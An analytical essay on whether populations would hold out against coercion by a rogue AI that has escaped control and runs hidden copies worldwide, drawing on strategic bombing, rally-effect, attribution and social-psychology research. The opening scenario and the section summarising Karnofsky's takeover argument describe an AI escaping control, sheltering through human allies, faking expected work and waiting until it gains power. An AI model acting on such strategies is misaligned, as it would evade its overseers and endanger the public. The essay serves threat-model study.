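# Would people hold out against an AI attacker they cannot find or punish?

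## Why attacks on civilians often fail to make people give in

Suppose that an AI system has escaped human control and is running many copies of itself on machines in dozens of countries. It cuts off electricity and water to several large cities, then tells their governments that it will restore them once they hand over a group of data centres. Nobody knows where most of the copies are, and there is no capital to bomb or leader to arrest. Would people hold out, or press their governments to hand over the data centres?

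In past wars, attackers have often hurt civilians to extract something from them or their rulers, and have often gained nothing. A stronger claim, known as the rally logic, is that attacking a population backfires because it hardens *resolve*, the willingness to keep bearing harm rather than concede what an attacker demands. If that holds in general, a rogue AI (an AI system acting outside human control and against human interests) would gain little from threatening people, however badly it could hurt them.

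But the people who held out in the past mostly knew who was attacking them. The enemy had territory, forces and leaders, and there was often some prospect of beating it. People attacked by a distributed AI, which runs as so many copies that losing any one site would not stop it, might have no known enemy, nothing to strike back at and no prospect of winning. No study seems to have tested this case directly, so the evidence comes by analogy from bombing, sabotage, terrorism and opinion polls. Some of these analogies are much closer than others.

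### Rallies and resolve

The rally effect is a rise in support for leaders, and in solidarity, after an attack or an international crisis. Researchers have studied it mostly through American polls on the president. Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, traces the definition to the political scientist John Mueller, who in 1970 set three conditions for an event to produce the effect. It had to be international, involve the United States and the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". A blackout across several cities is dramatic, but it is harder to say whether an attack counts as international when the software behind it runs on machines everywhere, including some in the country under attack.

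Most crises produce little or no rally. Early researchers put the average at 5 to 7 percentage points of approval, but they had picked famous crises. Much of the effect disappeared when later researchers used lists that others had compiled independently. Murray reports that Lian and Oneal found an average change of zero for major American deployments of force short of combat between 1950 and 1984. Oneal and Bryan found an average of 1.4 points across 41 crises. Only full-scale wars and spectacular attacks, such as those of 11 September 2001, reliably produced large shifts in opinion.

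Scholars still disagree about why some crises rally the public behind a leader and others do not. Some credit patriotism, because people under threat identify with their nation and its leader. Others credit politicians, because the public hears little criticism of a president while the opposition keeps quiet. *Rallying around the President* (*Social Science History*, 2016) compares American wars and security crises from 1950 to 2006 and ties rallies to national status. It finds that Americans rallied when a crisis offered a chance to reclaim damaged national honour, or when the president led an internationally authorised coalition. None of these explanations applies easily to an AI attacker. A nation may not lose honour when software attacks it, and the opposition may not keep quiet about who released the software.

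The Covid-19 pandemic is a loose but useful comparison, because it did enormous harm and there was no enemy to defy. *Vulnerable Americans rally around a president in a crisis* (Clarke, Stewart and Whiteley, 2020) finds that the expected rise in support for President Trump never came, and attributes this to partisan and ideological division.

A bigger problem with using rallies as evidence here is that they don't measure whether people refuse to concede, and only that refusal defeats coercion. Approval of leaders, solidarity among victims and refusal to concede are easy to confuse because they often appear together in stories about cities under attack.

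The size of the rise in a leader's approval after an attack is a poor measure of how determined the public is. Baum's *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* compares two surprise attacks on American soil. George W. Bush's approval rose 35 points after 11 September, from 51 to 86 percent. Franklin Roosevelt's rose only 12 points after Pearl Harbor, yet Americans went on to fight for nearly four years. In Baum's model, the people who rally are mainly independents and opposition supporters who mildly disapproved of the president beforehand, so a president with fewer of them has less approval to gain.

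Rallies in public support also fade, while an attacker can keep the power off for months. Mueller distinguished between the brief boost a president gets from a dramatic event and the slow loss of support that a continuing war causes. Later studies found that new crises rarely produce a rally when the country is already at war.

Solidarity is an equally poor guide to whether people will hold out. In January 2026 arsonists destroyed a cable bridge in Berlin and cut off power to about 45,000 households, roughly 100,000 people, in midwinter. According to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, numerous charities and around 40 soldiers joined the relief effort, and the city offered to cover hotel bills. This help made the outage easier to bear, but people who help their neighbours can still want the government to pay an attacker. The relief effort therefore doesn't show what Berliners would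 have done if the arsonists had offered to restore the power for money.

### Punishment and denial

Coercion means using threats or limited harm to make someone *choose* to comply. For example, an army might shell a town until the mayor hands over the keys to the power station. If the army storms the station instead, it doesn't need the mayor to comply.

There are two main ways to do it. Punishment means hurting an opponent, or what it values, so that it stops resisting. Denial means making an opponent unable to succeed, whether or not it is hurt. A little arithmetic shows where each one acts. Let *V* be the value of what the victims would give up by conceding, *p* their chance of keeping it if they hold out, and *H* the harm that conceding would spare them. Holding out makes sense as long as

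*p* × *V* > *H*.

Punishment works on *H* by making resistance hurt more. Denial works on *p* by convincing the victims that they will lose the thing anyway, so suffering for it is pointless. The rally logic is a claim about *V*. People who might have traded something away before an attack will not surrender it to whoever has just killed their neighbours, so the attack raises both sides of the inequality. Real people do not decide like this, or not only like this, but most arguments about coercion are about one of these three variables.

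*H* is the harm that conceding would prevent, which can be much less than the harm the attacker could do. If the blackouts would continue after the data centres were handed over, *H* is close to zero and people have no reason to concede. So a coercer also needs assurance, a believable promise that the harm will stop.

*Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape, is the standard study of whether punishing civilians works as coercion. It examines every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, a total of 40 cases according to Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* (2022). It reconstructs five in depth, those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. For each case, it assesses whether military pressure got the target to accept the attacker's political demands, and how much bombing contributed compared with ground or naval power. Punishing civilians was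 the most common strategy and was "rarely, if ever, effective". Killing or isolating leaders seldom worked either. Coercion succeeded mainly when the attacker could thwart the target's military plans.

Pape's best comparison comes from the Vietnam War, where the attacker, target and weapon stayed the same but the result changed. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it end the insurgency in the South, and failed. In 1972 similar air campaigns got the North to negotiate and halted its operations in the South for several years, yet they killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. If this kind of harm had made Hanoi give in, the earlier bombing should have been the more successful. Pape argues that the 1972 bombing worked because the North had switched from guerrilla war, which bombing could do little about, to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South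 Vietnamese troops could stop.

Kosovo in 1999, three years after the book came out, is a possible exception. NATO bombed Serbia, killing about 500 civilians and damaging the country's economic infrastructure, and its leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave up the province. Pape concedes that this is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect, but thinks the threat of a ground invasion explains the outcome better. Venable and Lukasik, historians who taught at the US Air Force's staff college, disagree in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (2021). They point out that Milosevic moved towards a deal only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, when he had become convinced that the alliance could and would wreck the country's infrastructure, though they say diplomatic and economic pressure mattered too. This disputed case looks more like the AI scenario than any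 other bombing case does, because in that scenario the weapon is the loss of services more than mass killing.

Venable and Lukasik mainly object to how Pape defines success. He counts a bombing campaign as successful only if the target gives in "long before complete military defeat". By that standard, bombing failed against Germany in 1945 because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even though the bombing had made that fight much easier. They also relay a common objection that Pape's categories are too rigid, since one raid can hurt civilians, cut off commanders and deprive the front of supplies at once. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, disputes the underlying premise that coercion is fundamentally different from war. These are fair points, and they mean that "punishment rarely wins concessions by itself" should not be read as "punishment has no effect". They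 do less to weaken the central finding, as Venable and Lukasik themselves agree that punishing civilians is unlikely to work.

A separate statistical study, Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), points the same way. It covered all the attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable, but the study found no effect from the vulnerability of its civilians or from its type of government. Overall, 19 of the 53 attempts succeeded, according to the tally that The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes from the article. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of civilian suffering.

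This evidence supports the rally logic less than people tend to assume, for two reasons. First, Pape and his successors recorded whether governments conceded. A government can hold out even when its people would gladly settle, and the record would look the same as if bombing had hardened public resolve. Second, Pape's cases begin when the bombing starts, so they leave out governments that gave in to the threat alone. A similar record of AI attacks would leave out any case where the AI got what it wanted with a warning.

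### Four ways of being out of reach

People who doubt that the bombing record applies to AI usually say that nobody could locate or punish such an attacker. This objection combines four conditions: the victims may not know who the attacker is, they may be unable to find it, it may have nothing to lose, and they may be unable to stop it. Each condition can hold without the others, and each has a different effect on how the victims weigh giving in against holding out.

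*Attribution* means identifying who carried out an attack, which is separate from knowing where the attacker is. In 2000 a boat full of explosives struck the American destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. According to *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024), the US government suspected al-Qaeda, but two presidents in a row declined to retaliate because they lacked the proof of responsibility they required.

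A far-left group that calls itself Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed the Berlin arson online, and OSW reports that the authorities confirmed that the claim was authentic. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation (DW, 2026). More than three weeks after the attack, Germany was offering a reward of one million euros for information leading to arrests (Malay Mail, 2026). Berliners could therefore direct their anger at a named group, although there was nobody to put on trial. With an AI attacker, everyone could easily know which system was responsible while no one could list the machines it ran on.

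Retaliation deters an attacker only if it can reach something the attacker values. An AI that makes demands clearly wants something, so it is more realistic to assume that its victims cannot reach what it values than that it has nothing to lose. Threats against a distributed AI are usually thought to be empty because destroying one copy of a program may do the program little harm when thousands remain. But whether victims can reach anything the AI values depends on engineering and politics, and the assumption that they cannot could turn out to be false.

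Berlin is more encouraging about stopping the harm, because engineers had completed a temporary repair by 7 January, while the arsonists were still free. Victims can sometimes do this without finding or hurting anyone, by repairing and protecting the attacker's targets. With an AI, they might also try *containment*, which means cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it needs without necessarily erasing it. Both are forms of denial, this time used by the defenders.

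If people cannot stop the attacker, the bombing evidence suggests that they are more likely to give in. Pape found that hurting people is a bad way to coerce them and that convincing them they will lose works better. An AI that nobody could stop would lower *p*, and people's expectations of victory would then matter more than their anger. Of the four conditions, this one most threatens the argument that attacks make people rally. If the attacker is only anonymous or well hidden, people can largely keep their hope of beating it.

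Attackers that victims *cannot* punish differ from those they choose not to punish. Greene's *War Without End* describes a run of Russian-linked sabotage across Europe. The perpetrators rarely claim these acts, the victims often attribute them ambiguously, and decisive retaliation almost never follows. Doubt and the fear of escalation restrain the victims in such a case, not a lack of targets, since Russia has a capital, an army and a great deal to lose.

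### Demands and anonymity

Unlike an attacker that only wants to destroy, one that wants a concession has to communicate with its targets, which makes it harder to stay hidden.

Pischedda and colleagues describe a basic problem with what they call unclaimed coercion, in which an attacker inflicts harm to win a dispute but denies responsibility or says nothing. Coercion has to communicate a demand, and victims who don't know who attacked them may not know what to concede, because they would infer different demands from, say, Russia and Iran. In practice, victims guess, because often only a few actors have both the motive and the means. When cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, Russia denied involvement and Estonian leaders accused it anyway, while officials of other NATO countries held back from blaming it. Anonymity can thus protect an attacker from bystanders' blame but not the victim's, partly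 because angry people need less evidence, as experiments on uncertain attribution suggest.

An AI could tell its victims what it wants without revealing who it is, as kidnappers do. But Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that retaliation works by damaging an attacker's interests, and that any demand reveals some of those interests. In Blagden's example, Russia would not need to know which NATO country had attacked it to strike at something all NATO countries value. By the same reasoning, an AI that demands data centres reveals that it values computing power, which governments can threaten.

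The argument is sound but limited, as Blagden admits that attacking shared interests may also harm states and civilians who did nothing. This problem is worse with an AI attacker, since hospitals and banks use the same data centres as the AI. The argument also assumes that defenders can threaten the interest an attacker reveals. A demand for more computing power shows what the AI wants next, but does not by itself expose what it already has.

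An attacker must also make its threats believable, which can give away information in two more ways. Anyone can send a ransom note after a blackout, so the real attacker must prove that it caused the damage and can undo it, and investigators can use that proof as evidence. Demonstrating an attack also helps defenders. Blagden notes that cyber weapons are poor instruments for threats because using one reveals the weakness it exploits, which defenders can then repair. An AI that blacks out a city to show that it can gives engineers a place to start looking for that weakness.

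Leaving an attack unclaimed can also make victims less likely to give in. In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon argue that victims may take heart from an unclaimed attack because it suggests the attacker is unwilling to risk an open fight. Victims may also doubt that an attacker who will not admit to the harm would keep a promise to end it.

Silence does give an attacker one advantage, since the public may not rally against giving in. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, describes deniable attacks, such as Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic, that hint at a demand without stating it and so let the target comply without drawing attention. A government that drops a policy some weeks after an unexplained cable break has not surrendered in public, and there may be no public outrage to stop it. An AI with modest aims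 could work that way for a long time. It would be much harder for an AI that wanted whole data centres, because people would notice them changing hands.

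## Three answers: people hold out, people give in, people fight the wrong enemy

An AI that cut off a city's power and made demands might unite people against it, or it might convince them that resistance was hopeless. People might also become as angry and stubborn as the victims of past bombing, but direct their anger at another country, the companies that build AI, or their own government.

No one seems to have argued fully for any of these answers for an AI that attacks and then bargains. Each answer combines research on AI or robots with findings about something else, such as air raids or prejudice, and most of the doubt is about whether the two can validly be combined.

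### People hold out

The argument for resistance runs like this:

1. A threat that everyone shares makes people see themselves as one group.
2. The more an outsider differs from all of them, the less their differences from one another seem to matter.
3. An AI differs from every human being more than any human enemy could.
4. An AI attack would therefore make people think of themselves as humans first, and as members of nations or parties second.
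5. People who think that way will not buy safety by giving an outsider power over the whole group, so hurting them makes them less willing to concede.

If this is right, an AI attack raises *V*, the value that people place on what they would have to give up.

The first two premises come from social psychology. Gordon Allport wrote in 1954 that each person belongs to groups of increasing size, from a family up to the human species, and that drawing attention to a larger group makes people more inclusive. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) asked whether robots could draw attention to the human species as a group. They studied robots as workers, so applying their results to an AI attacker is an extension. Their newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020), comes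 close to making that extension. It compares the effect of robot workers to the film *Independence Day*, where people put aside their differences to fight an alien invasion.

The researchers ran six studies with more than 3,000 participants. In most of these, they prompted some people to think about robots and then measured how everyone felt about other human groups. In one experiment, 323 people read an article either about robots increasingly taking jobs or about robot workers being a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs reported less anxiety about immigrants and about people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and they objected to fewer of these groups as neighbours. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant.

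In another experiment, 599 people rated members of the same groups for five roles, including their child's spouse, their doctor in a risky operation and their country's military commander. Some also rated an advanced humanoid robot for each role, and they scored the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other participants did. The robot may have given them a new sense of common humanity, or it may simply have made almost any human seem more suitable by contrast.

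A third experiment measured discrimination instead of attitudes. In it, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its workers. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29. The gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, but that change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

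The last two studies tested whether a sense of common humanity explains the effect. In one, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the robot workforce, a time when they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted a list of human groups into two boxes, one of which also contained the participant. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box, but were no less prejudiced overall than the others. Jackson and colleagues suspect that this was due to sampling error, or that the sorting task was so absorbing that it overwhelmed the effect of the prompt. The final study, of 607 people, used a simpler measure and found both a greater sense of common humanity and less prejudice, with similar results for White, Black and Hispanic Americans.

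In the remaining study, a survey of 181 people, those most anxious about robots were somewhat less prejudiced. This is the weakest of the six studies. Before running their regressions, the researchers scored each person's answers relative to that person's own average, so anyone who rated robots above their average had to rate something else below it. That step alone can shift the result in the direction the researchers predicted.

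The pooled effect across all the studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.26). No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. The nearest follow-up is Wang and Peng's *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* (2023), which surveyed mostly Chinese participants. Among 981 of them, those who expected AI to replace almost all jobs identified slightly more with humankind. This correlation can't show that the expectation caused the stronger identification.

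Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence of how people would respond to an attack. Nobody in these experiments lost anything or had to choose between suffering and conceding to a demand. Someone who would welcome an immigrant as a neighbour might still want the government to hand over a data centre. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after a brief prompt, while a blackout can last for weeks. An attack would be far more vivid than a questionnaire and might unite people far more, but we cannot infer that from these experiments.

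Two papers cast doubt on the third premise, that a non-human attacker is the clearest outsider. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) had 81 students play a price-guessing game in competing teams of two humans and two robots. After each round, someone on the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each player would get. The students treated humans better than robots in general, but they favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other team. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports four experiments in which people felt more empathy for teammates than for opponents, and this bias was as strong towards robots as towards humans.

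The robots in this game were friendly and threatened nobody. Still, people seem to care a great deal about who is on their side, and they don't decide that only by who is human. People whom an AI pays or protects might see it as a teammate.

The Covid-19 pandemic, a real non-human threat to everybody, gives another reason for doubt. Wang and Peng report unpublished surveys of 137 Chinese people in January 2020, before the outbreak, and 182 in June. Identification with the nation was about 0.6 standard deviations higher in June, but identification with humankind had not detectably changed. A virus has no intentions, so an AI that issues demands may be easier to unite against. But if people respond to it as members of their nations, they may hold out in each country and still fail to act together.

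### People give in

The argument that people would give in starts with how strong an AI attacker could be. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president. He has argued for years that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He says in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a conversation published by Wiblin and Harris, that equal ability and greater numbers "could really do it".

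The numbers come from a difference in cost, because training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. Karnofsky's illustration supposes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training would then be enough for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

or about 300 million copies working for a year. That is roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population, from a single training run. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and do research on running more copies per machine. The inputs are rough guesses, and other guesses would change the total a great deal, but the point survives large errors.

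Karnofsky admits that such a population would have an obvious weakness at first. If most copies ran in a few big data centres and people realised the copies were hostile, they could shut those centres down. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safer, and human allies could provide it by renting servers and buying property in their own names. Some might help for money or under threat, and others because the AIs promised to treat them well after taking over. AIs could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the work the company expected from them.

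This is an argument about AI, but it is about conquest, which needs nobody's agreement. It becomes an argument about coercion only with a further claim, which comes from the history of war: people under attack held out because they expected to hit back and eventually to win. The full chain is:

1. People endure attacks largely because they expect retaliation and victory.
2. AIs no cleverer than people could outnumber and outproduce the people fighting them.
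3. With copies in many places and human allies to shelter them, they would offer no target whose destruction ended the attack.
4. People would therefore stop expecting either retaliation or victory.
5. Once they had lost that hope, they would concede whatever the AI wanted in return for power and water, as long as they believed that it would keep its word.

In Pape's study of air campaigns, governments gave in mainly when they could no longer carry out their military plans, which fits the first premise. But Pape studied governments facing other governments, not people deciding whether to keep resisting software.

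Karnofsky's own views also give some reason for hope. Defenders can copy AIs too, and in the 2023 conversation with Wiblin and Harris he describes a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AIs at different companies to coordinate. People's chances are therefore worse the more of the world's AIs join an attack.

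He also suggested in that interview that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing. It could be helpful and harmless while people gave it more and more control, and by the time it acted there would be little left to fight over. People might therefore get no warning. An AI that does make threats, however, may be one that could not wait, perhaps because people were about to find or replace it. Its victims could then take a threat as evidence that they still had a chance.

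The last premise is hard to combine with the earlier ones. People have less reason to hope for victory against a stronger AI, but such an AI also has less reason to keep its promises once they have complied. People who see no hope in fighting might therefore see no hope in surrendering.

### People fight the wrong enemy

Resolve is useful to the victims only if they direct it at the attacker. The argument that they might not do so has five steps:

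1. After an attack, people want to hold somebody responsible.
2. When the real cause is hard to see or to punish, they tend to blame people whom they already distrust.
3. An AI attack would offer several candidates, such as a rival state whose data centres host some of the copies, the company that built the AI, and the government that failed to stop it.
4. Many victims would therefore rally with real determination, but against other human beings.
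5. Stopping the AI would require those same human beings to cooperate, so it would gain time and freedom without anyone accepting its demands.

Anger at a careless company or government could be entirely fair. It is misdirected only in that punishing them does not by itself stop copies of the AI that are already running elsewhere.

The evidence for the second premise comes from research on automation and immigration, which was not about AI attacks either. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 people. In American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also felt more negatively about immigrants. Further studies linked the same worries to support for tighter immigration rules, apparently because worried people saw immigrants as a threat to their material interests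 and their way of life. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of the experiments, in which participants had to choose whom to lay off. They picked a larger share of immigrants when automation was the reason for the layoffs.

This is nearly the opposite of the finding that robots make people less prejudiced, and Jackson and colleagues' own data contain evidence for both sides. They compared 37 nations and found that prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose there. *Perspective Taking and Non-Human Groups* cites both teams and describes the direction of the effect as "not yet fully understood".

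Jackson and colleagues offer two possible explanations, and both matter for an AI attack. One is that people need to know what is hurting them. Workers who lose their jobs to machines without realising it may blame foreigners instead. The other is that people need to see the machines as a group of beings. A humanoid robot on a factory floor can make them feel human by comparison, while a self-checkout till is just equipment that leaves them competing with one another for work. A distributed AI would look more like the till to most of its victims. They would see dead sockets and blank screens, and would have to trust someone else's claim that an AI was responsible.

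If people blame the wrong enemy, a government might not be able to redirect their anger by publishing evidence. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation threatened American jobs more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019). However, opinions about a sudden blackout would be newer and less settled than opinions about immigration.

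People might also turn on AIs that had nothing to do with the attack. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested whether reading about a bad act by one AI chatbot or human assistant changed participants' attitudes towards the rest of its kind. The paper's subtitle summarises the result: "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". This partly supports the case for holding out, because it suggests that people treat AIs as a group. But if defenders need trustworthy AIs to find and counter the hostile ones, a public that wants all AIs switched off could be a serious problem.

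### Where the answers part

The three answers disagree most directly about whether people need a known enemy. The argument for holding out works only if victims believe an AI is attacking them, because otherwise nothing reminds them of their common humanity. The argument that people will fight the wrong enemy holds only if they will find someone to blame whatever the evidence. People can give in without knowing who is attacking them, as long as they know what the attacker wants and how to hand it over.

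They also disagree about hope. If *p*, the chance of success, falls to zero, no amount of anger or solidarity can make up for it. Anyone who expects people to resist an unbeatable AI must therefore believe that people value refusal for its own sake, or that they would keep hoping despite the evidence. People do sometimes fight on in hopeless positions, but how often and for how long are historical questions.

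The *value of conceding* matters most to the argument that people would give in, which fails if nobody trusts the AI to stop once they concede. That argument also assumes that the AI is *out of reach*. If governments could contain it, people would have a reason to endure the blackouts while engineers worked. Containment might require rival states to shut down machines at the same time, and misplaced blame would ruin that cooperation.

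Dependence on the attacked systems could push people either way. People in a city without water have a strong reason to settle quickly, but depending on those systems also makes it frightening to leave an attacker in control of them or give it control of more.

There are also *collaborators*, people who side with the attacker. In *Independence Day*, humanity is on one side, but Wang and Peng point to Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the prospect of an alien invasion splits people into new factions, and some of them want the aliens to win. Karnofsky's argument relies on the AI having human allies of some kind, so the conflict would not simply be between humans and machines. These allies would be easier to find than the AI. Catching them could give the public an enemy it can punish and make it more determined, or it could start a hunt for traitors that leaves the AI alone.

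## Whether people need to know who attacked them

In the first days of a large blackout, people may not know whether a foreign state, a criminal gang, an AI or a software fault caused it. If they hold out only against an attacker they can identify, an AI could weaken their resolve just by leaving them in doubt. Survey experiments on cyberattacks test part of this idea by varying how sure the authorities are about the culprit. The Covid-19 pandemic is a more extreme case, a deadly threat with no culprit.

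### Certainty and retaliation

The most direct test is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, gave 2,025 Americans scenarios in which a cyberattack had hit the United States. Intelligence agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario, and 40 percent certain that it was the United Kingdom in the alternative. The scenarios also differed in the proposed means of retaliation and the risk of escalation, and participants chose the course they preferred. The random variation let the researchers separate the effect of certainty from the effects of the other features.

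Support for retaliation fell as people became less certain who had attacked. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, a news story about the study, puts the threshold for public support at about 60 percent certainty, but the threshold depended on which country was suspected. At 50 percent certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. When the evidence was thin, people relied on what they already thought of the country, and they gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals. The distinction between allies and rivals mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

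An AI attacker doesn't fit this design well. The suspects in the study were countries, and Americans already have opinions about China and Britain, but they may have no settled opinion about a particular AI. Modest evidence might turn them against an AI they see as a rival, but they might want much more if it is a system they use every day and like.

Doubt about the culprit may help explain why earlier surveys found less support for retaliating against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage, the certainty of attribution and its timing. Slow discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation against both cyber and physical attacks. Surprisingly, support was high whatever the scale of the damage, although other surveys had found that casualties make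 people keener to retaliate.

This suggests that an AI could do a lot of damage without provoking much reaction if it worked slowly and its sabotage looked like a series of accidents, at least until it made an open demand.

Uncertainty about who attacked also seems to reduce support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, as Jardine and Porter found in *Pick Your Poison*. They consider this partly good news because it helps keep conflicts from escalating.

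A study of future army officers seems at first to show the opposite. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, how their country should respond to an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. The attack was either armed or a cyberattack. About 41 percent of the cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, but only 5 percent did after an armed attack.

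Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. They called a response an escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from a proxy group to the state behind it, so a cyberattack left more room to escalate. To check how much this mattered, they calculated how often random choices would have counted as escalations. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 43 percent of random choices would have been escalations, compared with 54 percent of actual responses. After an armed attack by the same group, the figures were 29 percent and 9 percent. The counting rule can't explain the whole gap.

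In absolute terms, fewer cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran when it could deny involvement. Support was 27 percent when the Iranian army attacked and only 7 percent when the Iranian-sponsored group did, although 71 percent of the cadets in the second condition thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. One cadet reasoned that the United States couldn't necessarily prove Iran's involvement and would look in the wrong if it attacked Iran, but that it could attack the insurgents.

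The 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no stated sponsor are the closest to people facing an unknown attacker. When the researchers asked them whether a state was behind the group, 58 percent named one, most often Iran, China or Russia. Yet only 8 percent preferred to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72 percent chose the insurgents, who were a more obvious target. People attacked by a distributed AI might have no such target, so those who wanted to retaliate might have to choose between attacking a suspected backer and attacking nobody.

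### Retaliating and refusing to concede

These experiments measure whether people want to retaliate, but coercion succeeds only if they concede. A hospital might pay a ransom to recover its patients' records and still want the hackers in prison. Another victim might refuse to pay and also oppose a military strike, because it could hit the wrong country. So even if doubt about the culprit makes people less eager to retaliate, it may not make them more willing to give in.

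Pischedda and Cheon did measure willingness to concede. In their scenario, Russia warned of unpredictable consequences if NATO kept sending weapons to Ukraine, and an explosion then hit a NATO base in Poland that handled the weapons. Intelligence agencies thought Russia was probably responsible but couldn't rule out an accident. The participants lived in the United States. Some read that Russia had claimed responsibility, and the others read that Russia had denied it. Those who read the denial were less willing to comply with Russia's demand. The risk of escalation was about the same in both groups.

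This counts against the idea that anonymity alone makes people give in. But we can't infer much from it about a truly unknown attacker, because the participants had a prime suspect and knew what it wanted. The explosion was also in another country, and complying would not have restored anything the participants themselves had lost. People who have gone a week without running water might answer differently.

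*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also measures willingness to capitulate. It surveyed 800 British people about nuclear threats from Russia, so respondents knew who was threatening them. The paper explains that public opinion matters even though only a government can formally concede, because leaders find it easier to back down if the public would accept it. In experiments it cites, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public was in favour, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion.

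### Anger and fear

Research on emotions gives one reason why an unknown attacker might be more successful. Pischedda and colleagues summarise it as showing that anger makes people feel certain and want to blame someone, while fear makes them feel uncertain and examine the evidence more carefully. Angry people also tend to be optimistic and feel in control, whereas frightened people tend to be pessimistic and feel that events are controlling them.

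In the inequality from the start, *p* × *V* > *H*, anger would raise people's estimate of *p*, their chance of keeping what they have if they hold out, and fear would lower it. Anger would probably also raise *V*, the value they place on not conceding. If people can be angry only when they have someone to blame, an attacker nobody can identify would leave them mostly frightened, and perhaps readier to settle.

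There is good evidence that anger changes people's political views more than fear does after terrorism. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes three experiments with more than 2,000 people by the psychologists Alan Lambert and Fade Eadeh. In one, people read about either a terrorist attack or food intolerance, then rated a politician who favoured a military or a diplomatic approach to terrorism. In another, they wrote about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism, or about something unrelated. Across the experiments, anger was the main emotion behind shifts towards conservative views. Anger about terrorism increased support for aggressive military policies against Islamists, but it didn't change views on abortion or big business.

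Those participants knew whom to be angry with. But Eadeh's earlier research found that reminders of dangers in health care or the environment, which involved no foreign enemy, also changed people's political preferences through anger, this time in a liberal direction. Perhaps people only need to feel that somebody should have prevented the harm.

Anger can also make people surer about who attacked them. Pischedda and colleagues gave 402 American adults a report of a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties. In the report, intelligence agencies and the media suspected a made-up group called the Sons of Freedom. The researchers varied whether the attack hit the United States or a foreign country, and whether the group claimed it. When the group did not claim the attack, 51 percent of those who read about an attack on the United States were at least somewhat confident that the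 group was guilty, compared with 34 percent of those who read about an attack on a foreign country, even though the evidence was the same. When the group did claim it, there was no significant difference.

In the attacked country, 33 percent of people chose anger as the best description of how they felt, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers estimate that anger explains about a quarter of the difference in confidence. Fear was also more common in the attacked country, but it didn't explain any of the difference. This fits other research they cite, in which mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs became angry and were more likely to find the defendant guilty.

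The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers asked people who was responsible before asking how they felt. Some participants may have become angry because they had already settled on a culprit. That would fit research cited by Small et al., in which anger both results from blaming someone and leads people to blame.

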